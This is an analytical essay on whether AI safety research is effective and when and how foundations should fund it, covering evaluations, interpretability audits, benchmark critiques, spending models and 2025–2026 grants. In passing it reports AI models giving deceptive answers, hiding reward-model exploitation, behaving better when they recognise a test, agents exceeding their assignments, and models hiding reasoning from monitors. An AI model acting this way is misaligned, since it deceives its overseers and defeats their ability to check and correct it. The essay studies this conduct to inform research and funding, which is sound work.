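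One way round the problem is to look at real conversations. OpenAI reported in August 2025 that, in a sample representative of ordinary ChatGPT use, the rate of deceptive answers from its reasoning models fell from 4.8% for o3 to 2.1% for GPT-5. Users aren't running a test, so the fall is less likely to come from models recognising that they are being tested. But GPT-5 differed from o3 in many ways, so the comparison can't show how much of the fall is due to safety research.

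### Interpretability

If researchers could read a model's internal computations, it would matter less whether the model detected that it was being tested. Many have hoped to read them with the sparse autoencoder, a tool meant to break a model's internal activity into a large number of separate concepts, only a few of which are active at a time.

In March 2025 an interpretability team at Google DeepMind published disappointing results for sparse autoencoders. The team compared them with a linear probe, a much older and simpler tool, for detecting harmful intent in users' requests. A probe multiplies numbers inside the model by weights, adds up the results, and flags the request if the total is high enough. The probe was nearly perfect, even on kinds of requests that weren't in its training data, where the detectors built from sparse autoencoders did worse. The team decided to give research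 on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

A healthy field should do this kind of work, though critics could count it as money wasted on a fashionable tool. The researchers tested their own favourite method against a probe that needs little compute, published the result showing that their method did worse, and moved on. MIRI's secret project produced no such lesson for anyone else. The probe is also an interpretability tool, and developers can run it while a model is in use.

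Interpretability has been more successful in audits, in which researchers look for hidden faults in a particular model. In a study that Anthropic also published in March 2025, one group trained a model to exploit known flaws in reward models and not to admit it. Four other teams then tried to find out what was wrong with the model. Three had access to its weights and training data, and all three succeeded, partly by using sparse autoencoders. The fourth could only talk to the model, and failed. Because the successful teams could also search the training data, their success can't be credited to interpretability alone.

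Later in 2025 Anthropic used interpretability to audit Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The researchers found internal activity that seemed to represent the idea that a situation was artificial. When they suppressed it, the model misbehaved more often in some of the tests. The result was worrying, but it gave Anthropic a way to estimate how much of the model's good behaviour depended on recognising the test.

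Machines may soon do some of this research. In August 2026 Anthropic reported using automated researchers to mitigate ten alignment failures. If this becomes routine, fixing a known fault will get much cheaper, and the difficult part will be telling whether the fix works, because a system that searches for ways to improve a safety score may exploit flaws in the score instead of fixing the fault.

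### Whether safety scores measure safety

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) make the best-supported case that many safety scores are misleading. They suspected that several safety benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models, mostly measure how capable a model is. If so, a company could train a bigger model and present its higher safety score as progress in safety, which they call safetywashing.

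The researchers tested the idea on dozens of models. First they collected the models' scores on ordinary tests of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning, and put every test on the same scale. Then they found the weighted combination of scores that best captured the differences between the models. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation among chat models, so it works as a rough measure of general capability. Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how well each safety ranking agreed with the capability ranking. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and 0% means they are unrelated.

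Scores on two common benchmarks of alignment with human preferences had correlations of 78.7% and 62.1% with capability, compared with an average correlation of 67.5% among tests that openly measure capability. A model's scores on these alignment tests therefore added little information beyond its capability scores. The correlations with the computing power used in training were almost the same.

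Ren and colleagues, who work on AI safety themselves, found that some benchmarks do measure something separate from capability, though it was hard to guess in advance which ones. They want researchers to concentrate on goals of that kind, and they don't conclude that safety research is useless. Their objection applies much less to comparisons of one model before and after a safety method than to comparisons between different models. OpenAI and Apollo Research compared o3 with a specially trained o3, so a difference in model size can't explain the fall.

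Studies from 2026 suggest that the connection between capability and safety is less general than it had seemed. On *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests how models apply abstract human rights to people's actual lives, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm. The newer Gemini models were much more capable than an older one but only slightly safer. These results support one part of the case for safety research, since they suggest that developers can't just wait for better models to be safer. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in AI agents, similarly concludes that training aimed specifically at safety had reduced agents' vulnerability by considerably more than one would expect from capability gains alone.

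The 2026 studies also uncovered a different problem. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models. One benchmark, R-Judge, shows a model records of what an agent did and asks whether the agent's behaviour was unsafe. Its headline score, called F1, combines two things: how many of the unsafe records the model catches, and how often it's right when it calls a record unsafe. If a share π of the records is unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" gets

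F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so the useless strategy of labeling every record unsafe gets an F1 score of 0.69. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, although all of them could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

R-Judge's correlation with capability also depended on the scoring rule. Its correlation with a common knowledge test was 0.71 when the score weighted safe and unsafe records equally, but only 0.16 when it counted just the safe records that a model correctly recognised. Three of the benchmarks ranked the same 18 models quite differently. Wang and colleagues had earlier found an apparent trade-off between two of them, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, but it disappeared with 18 models, so correlations from such small samples can be unreliable.

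*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) found across 56 benchmarks that capability tests with the same label mostly agreed about which models were better, but safety tests with the same label often didn't. Safety tests could disagree without being bad, because "safety" may cover several unrelated qualities. For example, a model that refuses to help someone build a bomb may still obey malicious instructions hidden in a web page. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) adds that a more capable model can be more dangerous just because it can do more. GPT-2, released in 2019, was too weak to help anyone design a weapon, so it would have looked very safe on a test of whether models give such help.

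A funder therefore shouldn't accept a higher safety score as evidence of success without asking what the test measures and whether a bigger model would have scored as well anyway. It's also reasonable to expect more from the field's methods after so many papers. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), instructing agents to behave safely reduced unsafe behaviour by only 5–10% in several studies. Agents often recognised that an action was unsafe and took it anyway.

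### Whether the research mainly improves products

Another objection is that the methods work but mostly benefit the companies that sell AI. Learning from human preferences is the obvious example. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, say that it began as a safety technique but also makes a model more helpful to its users. They think there is no clear boundary between safety and capabilities research, and that companies have a commercial reason to do the kinds of safety research that improve their products.

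A critic who says this concedes that the research has some value, if it improves a product that hundreds of millions of people use. The critic can still object that companies would have paid for the work without charitable or public money, or that the work did harm. A technique meant to make AI safer helped make ChatGPT's success possible, and that success drew enormous investment into AI. If general intelligence is dangerous and more investment brings it closer, this technique, the field's most successful result, may have raised the risk.

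Christiano defended the work in 2023, arguing that the technique was simple enough for others to find soon anyway, and that researchers needed a basic method that works before they could study how it fails. The first argument is probably right, but if so, the safety researchers also deserve little credit for the technique's benefits.

Some safety methods make a product slightly worse, which is good evidence that they aren't just product development. In early 2025 Anthropic published a test of filters that check users' requests and its model's answers, and block help with things such as chemical weapons. Of 10,000 artificial prompts designed to get round the model's safeguards, 86% succeeded without the filters and 4.4% succeeded with them. The filters also increased computing costs by about 24% and led the model to refuse slightly more harmless requests. In May 2025 Anthropic began using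 filters of this kind with a new model, Claude Opus 4.

This meets the standards of adoption and measured fall, and it concerns a danger that could kill many people. The protection is incomplete, since at least one person got past the filters on every question in a public contest that February. It also does little about a model that pursues its own goals, because it guards against misuse by people.

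Funders can also use the division between useful products and safety to help decide what to support. Delaney and colleagues identified areas that leading companies had published very little on and had little commercial reason to enter, such as the risks from many AI systems interacting. Outside funding in these areas is less likely to duplicate the companies' work, though that alone doesn't make the research promising.

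### Whether findings carry over to later models

The hardest objection to answer is that results on present models may not apply to the machines people worry about. Ren and colleagues quote a version common among alignment researchers, that "capabilities might generalize further than alignment techniques". In an unfamiliar situation, a model might keep its skills but lose the good behaviour it learned in training.

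Learning from human preferences has a specific form of this problem because it depends on people judging a model's answers. Delaney and colleagues note that this gets harder as the answers become harder to understand. A person can tell whether a poem is good, but may not notice a subtle security hole in 10,000 lines of code. If the model learns that such holes go unnoticed, the training rewards it for hiding them.

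Experience since 2025 gives some reason to doubt that safety research carries over to later models. Britain's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its assignment several times as often as an earlier OpenAI model did, so such faults don't automatically shrink from one generation to the next. The public results don't show which safety methods OpenAI applied to each model or what would have happened without them, so they don't prove that the earlier research failed to carry over. The longer history is more encouraging, because learning from human preferences started with simulated robots and still worked on language models that were far larger and built quite differently.

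Researchers can also test for transfer directly. In December 2023 OpenAI published an experiment in which a weak model stood in for the human supervisor and a much stronger model for a future machine. The researchers trained the strong model on the weak model's answers, mistakes included, and measured how much of its ability survived:

share of the gap recovered = (strong model trained by weak model − weak model) ÷ (strong model trained on correct answers − weak model)

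The result would be 0 if the strong model merely copied its supervisor and 1 if the supervisor's mistakes did no harm. On language tasks, a model at the level of GPT-2 could train GPT-4 to perform at about the level of GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, much better than the supervisor itself. The results were considerably worse for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the task that matters most for alignment.

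OpenAI's experiment is about as close as anyone can get to studying how to supervise a superintelligence without having one. Its main limitation is that the weak model's mistakes may differ from those people make. The strong model also had no incentive to deceive its supervisor. A model that deliberately exploited its supervisor's blind spots would be much harder to supervise.

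## Whether to spend now or wait

If today's findings might not apply to the machines people worry about, a funder could save the money for research on those machines when they exist or nearly exist. This criticism is that AI risk work is premature, which is milder than calling it useless.

### The case for delay

In *Shouldn’t we spend money on AGI safety, just in case?*, Bouchard argues that "delay is rational" if you know nothing about how a danger will arise and expect to know more later, though she agrees that it's usually prudent to plan early for a risk. She would raise the budget if evidence of danger appeared or if researchers learned something they could use to reduce it. Until then, she would spend only the low millions, on looking for signs of danger, as volcanologists do. The main goal of the Global Volcano Risk Alliance, for example, is to monitor volcanoes better, if possible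 with a dedicated satellite.

Bouchard's plan works only if evidence about AI appears early enough for funders to hire researchers and for the researchers to get results. She also seems to assume that someone will discover the missing knowledge whether or not safety funders pay for it. That is probably true of knowledge about how to build AI systems, which AI companies are looking for anyway, but less likely to be true of knowledge about how to test or correct them.

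The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022) for delaying spending because money invested now will pay for far more analysis later. He had made the same argument three years earlier in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, where he also said that people usually anticipate problems usefully when they have a concrete design to look at. When the interviewers suggested that building a research field takes time, he asked them to imagine people in the year 1000 setting up a field to study nuclear war. He thinks people should build a field just before they need it. He also worries that decades of false alarms would lead the public to ignore a real one.

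Hanson thinks some researchers should always work on AI risk, because someone has to keep asking whether it is time to spend more. "A dozen could be fine," he told AI Impacts, or perhaps a hundred if their work also advanced a subject such as decision theory.

Hanson is confident that there will be time to react because he thinks most innovation consists of many small improvements, as in the speed of locomotives since 1800, and he expects the same of AI. If an AI that schedules taxis stops sending them to the right places, he argues, the taxi firm will notice and replace it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI and used to share a blog with Hanson, described what Hanson calls a very "lumpy" future, where much of the progress comes in a few big jumps and a single AI suddenly overtakes everything else on Earth. In that case, people could only prepare beforehand.

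But smooth progress can still be fast. At the rate METR measured, many small steps could fit into the time it takes to train one doctoral student. In 2019 Hanson thought human-level AI was at least a century away, and his advice was much safer on that assumption.

By Hanson's own standard, the time to wait may also be over for some of the work. He says people should usually wait until a problem appears in a substantial form, and in 2022 he wrote that no machine-learning system seemed "remotely inclined to mount a coup". The 2026 attack on Hugging Face gave researchers a detailed example of agents exceeding their instructions, the kind of detail he had said was missing. It wasn't a coup, though, and people discovered it and responded, much as Hanson would expect.

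### Which work to do early

Bouchard and Hanson mostly treat all early work alike. Ord distinguishes between kinds of it in his 2014 essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, on when an hour of work does most to prevent human extinction or a comparable disaster.

Ord's reason for waiting is what he calls nearsightedness, the difficulty of seeing what a threat will look like when it is still far away. Suppose someone spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safer. She may then find that another risk was more important, that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway, or that she should have worked on regulation. Later researchers may also have tools that make the same work much easier. For these reasons, Ord thought specific research in 2014 might well be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

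Other work is worth more if people do it early. A field heading in the wrong direction wastes more effort the longer it continues, so Ord would set its course early. A researcher who learns a skill at 25 can use it for longer than one who learns it at 55, and an organisation that fixes its management benefits every year afterwards. An hour spent recruiting might lead to a hundred hours of later work, because some recruits will bring in others. However, a movement that grows too quickly may lose its original values or collapse. Ord thought building up or redirecting the field early could produce ten times as much value.

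Ord also considered research that has to happen in stages, like the storeys of a skyscraper, where adding workers at the end can't make up for a late start. He was least sure about this factor. The examples he knew from business suggested starting only a couple of years ahead.

He concluded that people should put more effort into directing and building the field over the next decade, and leave more of the specific research for later. He made exceptions for research that would show whether a risk was credible, win academic respect or help a movement attract supporters. One commenter thought the last exception especially important, because people who only talk about doing research tend to attract others who like talking about it.

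MIRI's theoretical work from those years fits Ord's warning fairly well. But a critic who cites his "less than a tenth" in 2026 should account for its date. Ord had in mind a decade that ended in 2024, and he relied on a survey whose median expert expected an even chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. By his own schedule, specific research should now get a larger share. Bouchard's programme, though, is largely what Ord calls course setting, so he gives her a good reason to start it now.

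### A simple model

Suppose a donor can spend a dollar on AI safety research now, or invest it and spend the proceeds in *T* years. If the investment earns a yearly return of *r* after inflation, the dollar grows to (1 + *r*)^*T* dollars. Each of those achieves *m* times as much as a dollar today. But they come too late if the dangerous system has already arrived, and *S* is the chance that it hasn't. On average, waiting is better if

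(1 + *r*)^*T* × *m* × *S* > 1

At a return of 5%, a dollar grows to about $1.63 in ten years. The donor should then wait in the following cases:

| A later dollar achieves (*m*) | Wait if *S* is above | Equivalent yearly chance of arrival |
|---|---|---|
| The same (1) | 61% | below 4.8% |
| Half as much again (1.5) | 41% | below 8.5% |
| Ten times as much (10) | 6% | below 24% |

The last column assumes that the system is equally likely to arrive in any year, if it hasn't arrived already.

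The bottom row is a problem for people who want to spend now because time is short. If *m* is 10, even a donor who is 90% sure that the system will arrive within ten years should keep the money, since the remaining 10% is more than the 6% needed. If Bouchard is right that money could become millions of times more effective, a one-in-a-million chance of having ten years would be enough. So a donor who wants to spend now has to argue that *m* is fairly small, not just that general intelligence might come soon.

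Forecasts matter more at the top of the table. The experts who gave roughly a 40% chance of general intelligence by 2050 would almost certainly put *S* above 61% for the next ten years, so they should wait even if research gets no more productive. Someone who shares the Metaculus forecasters' median of 2032 would put *S* below 50%, and so should spend now if *m* is 1 but might have to wait if *m* is 1.5.

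### What the model leaves out

In the model, *m* rises by itself while the donor waits, but early research may cause that rise. Suppose later funders will spend $10 billion, and a $1 million study now would make that spending 0.1% more effective. The study would then be worth $10 million of later money. If the donor instead invested the $1 million at 5% for ten years, it would grow to $1.63 million. Since *m* and *S* affect both sums equally, the study is worth about six times as much whatever their values.

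That 0.1% is invented, and many studies will not improve later spending at all. But the calculation shows why some research can be worth funding now even if critics are right that research will be far more productive later. The case is strongest for work that later researchers can build on, such as finding out that models behave differently when they recognise a test.

Some work also takes years no matter how much money is available. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* gives the example of building a community of AI safety researchers in China. This would be more valuable if artificial general intelligence is far off, partly because building the community would probably take a long time. So a donor who thinks it is far off still has a reason to start funding such work now.

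Finally, the model assumes that every dollar spent in a given year does as much good as the first, but donors usually fund the best projects first. A donor who saves $100 million for ten years and then spends it all at once will have to fund much weaker projects than one who spends $10 million a year. So even if the formula favours waiting, saving all the money is usually a mistake. Hanson's dozen researchers and Bouchard's low millions both allow for this.

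Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built a larger model that includes falling returns and lets research become cheaper or more expensive as it accumulates. A single funder starts with $4 billion and decides each year how much to spend on research, how much on influence over AI developers, and how much to save. The chance of a good outcome follows an S-shaped curve, so the first efforts hardly raise it, further efforts raise it quickly, and later ones add little.

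The estimated best spending rate ranged from about 5% to 35% of the fund a year. Both extremes assumed that safety was hard to achieve, but the highest rate assumed a median date of 2030 for general intelligence and the lowest assumed 2050. Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders were spending at most 3% at the time. Even the lowest rate would have meant about $200 million in the first year, far more than Bouchard's figure in the low millions.

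The outcome was much better if an alarm sounded shortly before general intelligence arrived, letting the funder spend some of the remaining money at the last minute. The alarm also raised the best spending rate, although one might expect it to favour saving.

As Cook and Corlouer stress, these results depend on guesses about how productive the research is, so they can't refute the view that present research achieves almost nothing. The model also doesn't account well for research that other people would do anyway, which Ord gives as one reason to wait.

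### Saving until AI can do the research

Some people who expect powerful AI soon also advise large donors to wait, for almost the opposite reason to Hanson's. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a podcast episode from July 2026, the philosopher Will MacAskill and his colleague Tom Davidson discuss a period in which AI systems speed up AI research and so improve very quickly. They think investments might grow tenfold to a hundredfold by then. Donors could also buy research labour from AI systems instead of spending years recruiting people. On this view, donors wouldn't have to spend their money before general intelligence arrives, because it would still be useful afterwards. But MacAskill worries that philanthropy might depend on lessons from the real world, which more AI labour couldn't speed up.

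Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* replies that other donors' money will grow just as fast, because much of it is already in AI companies. Suppose a donor could give $1 billion this year and supply half of the total funding. If she waits until her money has grown tenfold, she may give $10 billion in a year when the total is $1 trillion. Her share would fall from 50% to 1%. If impact is proportional to share, waiting would make her impact fifty times smaller.

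That assumption is too strong, because it means that $1 trillion from all donors together would achieve no more than $2 billion. But Manifund is right that *m* can be below 1 if a lot of other money arrives first. In a draft, MacAskill suggested that a large donor might give away about 5% of her budget before the end of 2029, and Manifund would raise this to 30–50%.

A commenter on the post quoted a harsher objection from Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI. He thinks that by the time of the intelligence explosion, either people will already have lost or things will be going well and money will be plentiful. Carol N (2026), who wrote the post, answered that MacAskill is less focused on extinction than Mowshowitz is. MacAskill thinks that if humanity survives, its future could still turn out much better or much worse, and that donors may be able to influence which. If so, his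 advice applies better to that later work than to AI risk work, because a donor can't leave AI systems to make AI trustworthy unless she already has some reason to trust them.

The investment may also fail. Cook and Corlouer named the FTX Foundation as one of the field's important funders, and less than three weeks later the cryptocurrency exchange behind it went bankrupt. Chen (2026) suspects that several of the field's funders depend heavily on AI shares, and asks in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* how likely the leading AI companies are to lose something like 80% of their value within two years. One person he consulted reported that Anthropic's Claude had estimated 10%, but said their own guess would have been higher.

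This matters for the formula because AI shares will probably do best if AI advances quickly, when a donor who waits is most likely to be too late. Imagine two equally likely futures. In one, her money grows tenfold, but the dangerous system arrives before she spends it. In the other, AI stalls and she loses half her money, but she has time to spend the rest. Her money grows 5.25-fold on average, and *S* is 50%. Multiplying them gives 2.6, which favors waiting, but each dollar she saved does no good in the first future and 50 cents' worth in the second, an average of 0.25 if *m* is 1. She would have done better to spend the money at the start, unless MacAskill is right that money would still be useful after the system arrives.

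### Pascal's mugging

Evans would say that anyone doing these sums has already been tricked. His objection comes from a thought experiment about the philosopher Blaise Pascal. A mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return twice the money tomorrow. Pascal refuses, so the mugger keeps raising the offer. If the wallet contains *w* and the mugger has a probability *p* of paying the promised sum *V*, then handing it over has the higher expected value whenever

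*p* × *V* > *w*

If Pascal's wallet holds $100 and the chance of payment is one in a billion, any promise above $100 billion has a higher expected value than the money in the wallet. Pascal can't say the chance is exactly zero, so he gives up his wallet. He could have kept it by insisting that bigger promises are less believable, so that the probability of payment, *p*, falls at least as fast as the promised amount, *V*, rises.

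Evans thinks people who raise money for AI safety use the same trick. They admit that a disaster is unlikely, or that they have little chance of preventing one, but make up for this by counting billions of imaginary future people who live for billions of years, perhaps only as software. This is a good objection to anyone who really argues that way.

According to Bouchard, advocates of AI risk work typically believe that general intelligence is more likely than not within ten years and that it has a 5% to 95% chance of killing all or most people. Even the lowest of those numbers implies a risk of about 2.5%, or one in forty, and people buy insurance against much less likely events. Bouchard thinks the numbers are far too high and the evidence for them thin, which is an ordinary disagreement about evidence.

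The chance that the money will make a difference may still be very small. Suppose a programme costing $1 billion lowers the risk of human extinction by one in ten thousand. With about eight billion people alive, it would save 800,000 lives on average, not counting future people. Nobody knows whether one in ten thousand is realistic. But unlike Pascal, a funder can look for evidence and lower the estimate if the research keeps failing.

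High stakes also don't determine when a donor should give. The number of lives at risk multiplies the value of a dollar by the same amount now and later, so it cancels out of the formula. Chappell avoids the charge of Pascal's mugging by relying on a risk of just 1% within five years. At that rate, *S* is about 98% for ten years, and the formula favours waiting even if *m* is 1. A 1% risk may be a good reason to set money aside, but spending it soon needs a further argument, such as that early research will improve later research.

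### Where the two sides disagree

Critics and defenders who disagree about *S* usually disagree about *m* too. A critic who thinks general intelligence requires an idea nobody has had yet will set both high, while a defender who expects it to grow out of present methods will set both lower. The two sides can therefore confidently reach opposite conclusions from the same formula.

Estimating *m* separately for each kind of work would help. It may well be 10 or more for proofs about idealised agents, and it is probably close to 1 for tests of agents that companies already use. A funder who accepted both estimates would postpone most of the proofs and pay for the tests now.

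Neither side has measured *m*, though past research offers some clues. If Christiano is right that others would soon have discovered how to train models on human preferences, a funder who waited in 2017 would have lost little by not funding that project.

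## How private foundations fund AI risk work

Coefficient Giving, the largest private funder of AI risk work, has decided not to delay its grants. By its own count, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. It argues that powerful AI may arrive within a few years and that organisations need time to hire and plan, so a grant now helps them more than the same grant in two years. It thinks *S* and *m* are both low in the formula for a donor who might wait.

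An unofficial tally of the field's funders puts the foundation's 2025 grants at about $400 million, compared with the foundation's own figure of $351 million. The tally includes only the published grants from two of the foundation's funds, one for AI and one for global catastrophic risks in general. The foundation describes its own figure as covering technical safety, security and field-building, and doesn't mention AI policy, which it also funds. Policy grants are probably the main reason the tally is higher. If so, the foundation's total for AI risk work in 2026 will also be higher than its stated $1 billion.

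### The other funders

Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors on where to give and runs some funds of its own. A Longview staff member said it directed over $60 million to AI safety in 2025, more than twice its 2024 total. The tally's 2026 estimate of $350 million comes from doubling the increase in a running total on Longview's website, which rose from $89 million to $266 million in the first half of the year. This is weak evidence, because one unusually large gift in the spring would make the estimate much too high.

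The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It made 89 grants worth about $35 million in 2025 and plans to give $20 million to $40 million in 2026. Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, gave about $10 million to 27 AI safety projects in 2025, with a focus on academic research.

The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI, could eventually outspend all of them. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) describes a tax filing that put the foundation's holdings at about $167 billion at the end of 2025. If it gave away 1% of that in a year, it would spend more than Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026.

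So far, AI risk work has received little of this money. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports that the foundation gave away about $7.6 million in 2024, including $1 million for an AI safety fund and $950,000 for alignment research at the University of California, Berkeley. In 2025 it gave away about $41 million, but $40.5 million of that went to 208 community organisations, according to OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* (2026), leaving almost nothing for AI risk work. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announces another $50 million for 163 non-profits, for work such as community services, the arts and local journalism.

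The foundation's "AI resilience" programme, run by OpenAI co-founder Zaremba, is more relevant. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, he reported that grants worth more than $130 million were nearly final. The money covers biological threats, computer security, the safety of AI models, and the effects of AI on young people, but he gives no breakdown. Work on young people mostly falls outside AI risk work, and air filters that stop any pathogen are hard to classify. The $1 billion that the foundation will spend covers all its causes, including disease research. In *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构* (2026), the Chinese business site TMTPost reported in December that the foundation had approved commitments of that size over eight months and had paid out several hundred million dollars.

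| Funder | AI safety grants, 2025 | Expected, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million (own figure) | Over $1 billion (own figure) |
| Longview Philanthropy | Over $60 million (staff member's figure) | $350 million (outside estimate) |
| OpenAI Foundation | Almost nothing | $250 million (outside estimate) |
| Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss non-profit | $30 million (outside estimate) | $100 million (own plan) |
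| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $20–40 million (own plan) |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million (outside estimate) |

Adding up a column would count some money twice, because funders give to each other and to the same pooled funds. The OpenAI Foundation's $1 million in 2024 went to a fund at the Meridian Institute. This was almost certainly the AI Safety Fund, which the institute ran at the time with over $10 million from AI companies (including OpenAI), Schmidt Sciences, Tallinn and others, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Adding the foundation's grants, the companies' gifts and the fund's own awards together could count the same million three times. Schmidt Sciences also pays into the Alignment Project, a £27 million programme run by Britain's AI Security Institute, which says that governments and companies contribute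 too.

### How foundations choose grants

Most of Coefficient Giving's grants start with its own staff rather than an application. A staff member looks for an organisation that could use money well, or for a gap that a new organisation could fill. They talk to the people involved, discuss a budget with them, and write up the case. A typical grant then needs active approval from only one other person. The foundation recently cut steps from this process to speed it up. It approved $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman's institute for mathematicians 12 days after first speaking with him.

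Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution, its largest for AI safety, took only a little longer. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports that six weeks passed between the first conversation and confirmation. Resolution, an alignment organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, was a month old when Pirate Wires reported the promised grant in *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026). The foundation kept some control by making $52 million depend on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs. Resolution gets the other $108 million in any case.

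In a request for proposals, the funder publishes a list of topics and anyone qualified can apply. Early in 2025, Coefficient Giving offered about $40 million for technical research on 21 topics. Applicants began with a 300-word summary, and staff invited the more promising ones to write a full proposal. This process gives unknown researchers a better chance than a staff search does. Applicants choose their own methods but must work on the funder's topics, which leaves no option for researchers who think all 21 are the wrong questions.

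In regranting, a funder gives a budget to an individual or an organisation, which chooses smaller grants to make from it. Manifund runs a platform where individual regrantors decide independently and publish their decisions, sometimes within days. It made 234 grants in 2025 with about $6 million, or roughly $26,000 each, while the average Coefficient Giving grant in the unofficial tally was about $1.8 million. FAR.AI, a non-profit that does its own safety research, also regrants, and received $12 million from Coefficient Giving to support other researchers. Its page *Grantmaking* says it can consider only people nominated by experts with a strong track record, because it has too few staff to evaluate more. FAR.AI therefore cannot consider a good researcher whom none of those experts knows.

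The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses the most unusual method, called the S-process. Several recommenders read the applications separately. For each applicant, each recommender draws a curve showing how much good another dollar would do at each level of funding. The curves usually fall, since the first $50,000 may pay for a researcher and the next $50,000 for office improvements. A computer program gives each recommender a share of the budget and simulates them taking turns allocating it. At each turn, the program gives a small sum to the applicant for whom it would do the most good according to that recommender's curves, given what everyone has already allocated. The recommenders then discuss the results and can redraw their curves. The donor makes the final decision.

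Suppose one of three recommenders values the next dollar for an odd project at 10 and the other two value it at 0, while all three value a familiar training course at 6. A committee that averaged the scores would prefer the course, which averages 6 to the odd project's 3.3. In the S-process, the first recommender's share of the money goes to the odd project until she thinks another dollar would do more good at the course. The S-process can therefore fund ideas that most experts dismiss, including some good ones, but one person's bad judgement can also be enough to get a project funded.

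### What recent grants pay for

A sample of 14 grants that Coefficient Giving made or announced in 2025 and 2026, or shortly before, funded a mix of work, although critics often assume that these foundations mainly pay people to prepare for an imminent superintelligence. Seven of the grants have published amounts. The other seven come from a list of the foundation's newest grants that someone on the Effective Altruism Forum compiled during an argument with Bouchard.

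| Main purpose | Recipients |
|---|---|
| Research on making AI systems safe | Resolution ($160 million); Redwood Research (over $70 million); FAR.AI ($28.7 million); a team at the universities of Waterloo and Carleton ($412,500); the University of Maryland; Meridian Cambridge |
| Testing and measuring AI systems | Epoch AI ($68 million); METR with the research institute RAND; OpenMined |
| Training and recruiting | Tsimerman's institute ($10 million); ARENA ($1 million); BlueDot Impact |
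| Policy | Centre for the Governance of AI; a workshop at a machine-learning conference |

Some of these grants serve several purposes. The $28.7 million also pays for a fellowship and a governance team, according to Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI*, which copies the foundation's own description. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* describes ARENA as a program that teaches machine-learning engineering to people who want to do alignment research.

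Much of the work would be worth considering even if general intelligence were fifty years away. The Maryland researchers study whether language models can hide their reasoning inside text that appears to be about something else. OpenMined is developing a way to test a model on secure hardware, which could let a company and a tester keep the model and the test secret from each other. The Waterloo team's grant could make AI agents safer and more reliable, according to the University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025). Epoch's data on the pace of AI progress would be as useful to someone who doubts that general intelligence is near as to someone who fears that it is.

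Resolution's grant is the only one of the 14 that depends heavily on short timelines. Resolution justifies its size and speed by saying that superintelligence might arrive in the next few years and that small academic teams can't keep pace with the companies. If general intelligence were far off, its research might still be useful, but there would be little reason to pay for so much of it so quickly. This one grant accounts for $160 million of the roughly $338 million in the seven grants with known amounts, so the critics are closer to right when we count money rather than grants.

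The sample isn't random, because the foundation chose to publicise its biggest grants and nobody has published comparable figures for all the others. The sample fits the foundation's statement that most of its AI work is worth doing even if transformative AI is a long way off, as long as "most" refers to the number of grants.

Bouchard's objection in that argument was about how general intelligence would be built rather than when. She counted at least five proposed routes to it and thought the foundation's grants were relevant to at most one. The other user asked why experiments on present models wouldn't teach researchers something useful about AI in general. Bouchard answered that researchers would have learned little about general intelligence from a thousand times more research on the symbolic programs of thirty years ago, which followed human-written rules. She also warned that techniques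 based on a wrong theory might make an otherwise safe machine dangerous.

Bouchard is right that most of the research in the sample assumes some resemblance between present and future systems, but one chance in five isn't a bad bet. By Christiano's 1/*p* limit, a guess with a 20% chance of being right makes present spending at most five times less effective. Bouchard said that five was an arbitrary number of routes and that there might be millions. Her case therefore depends on denying that the success of present methods makes their route any more likely than the others.

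### A few donors with similar views

In 2025, Coefficient Giving supplied about 72% of the money in the table of funders. If the estimates for 2026 are right, its share will fall to about 57%. Most of its money comes from one couple, Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. If Coefficient Giving misjudges a topic, researchers on that topic have few other funders to turn to.

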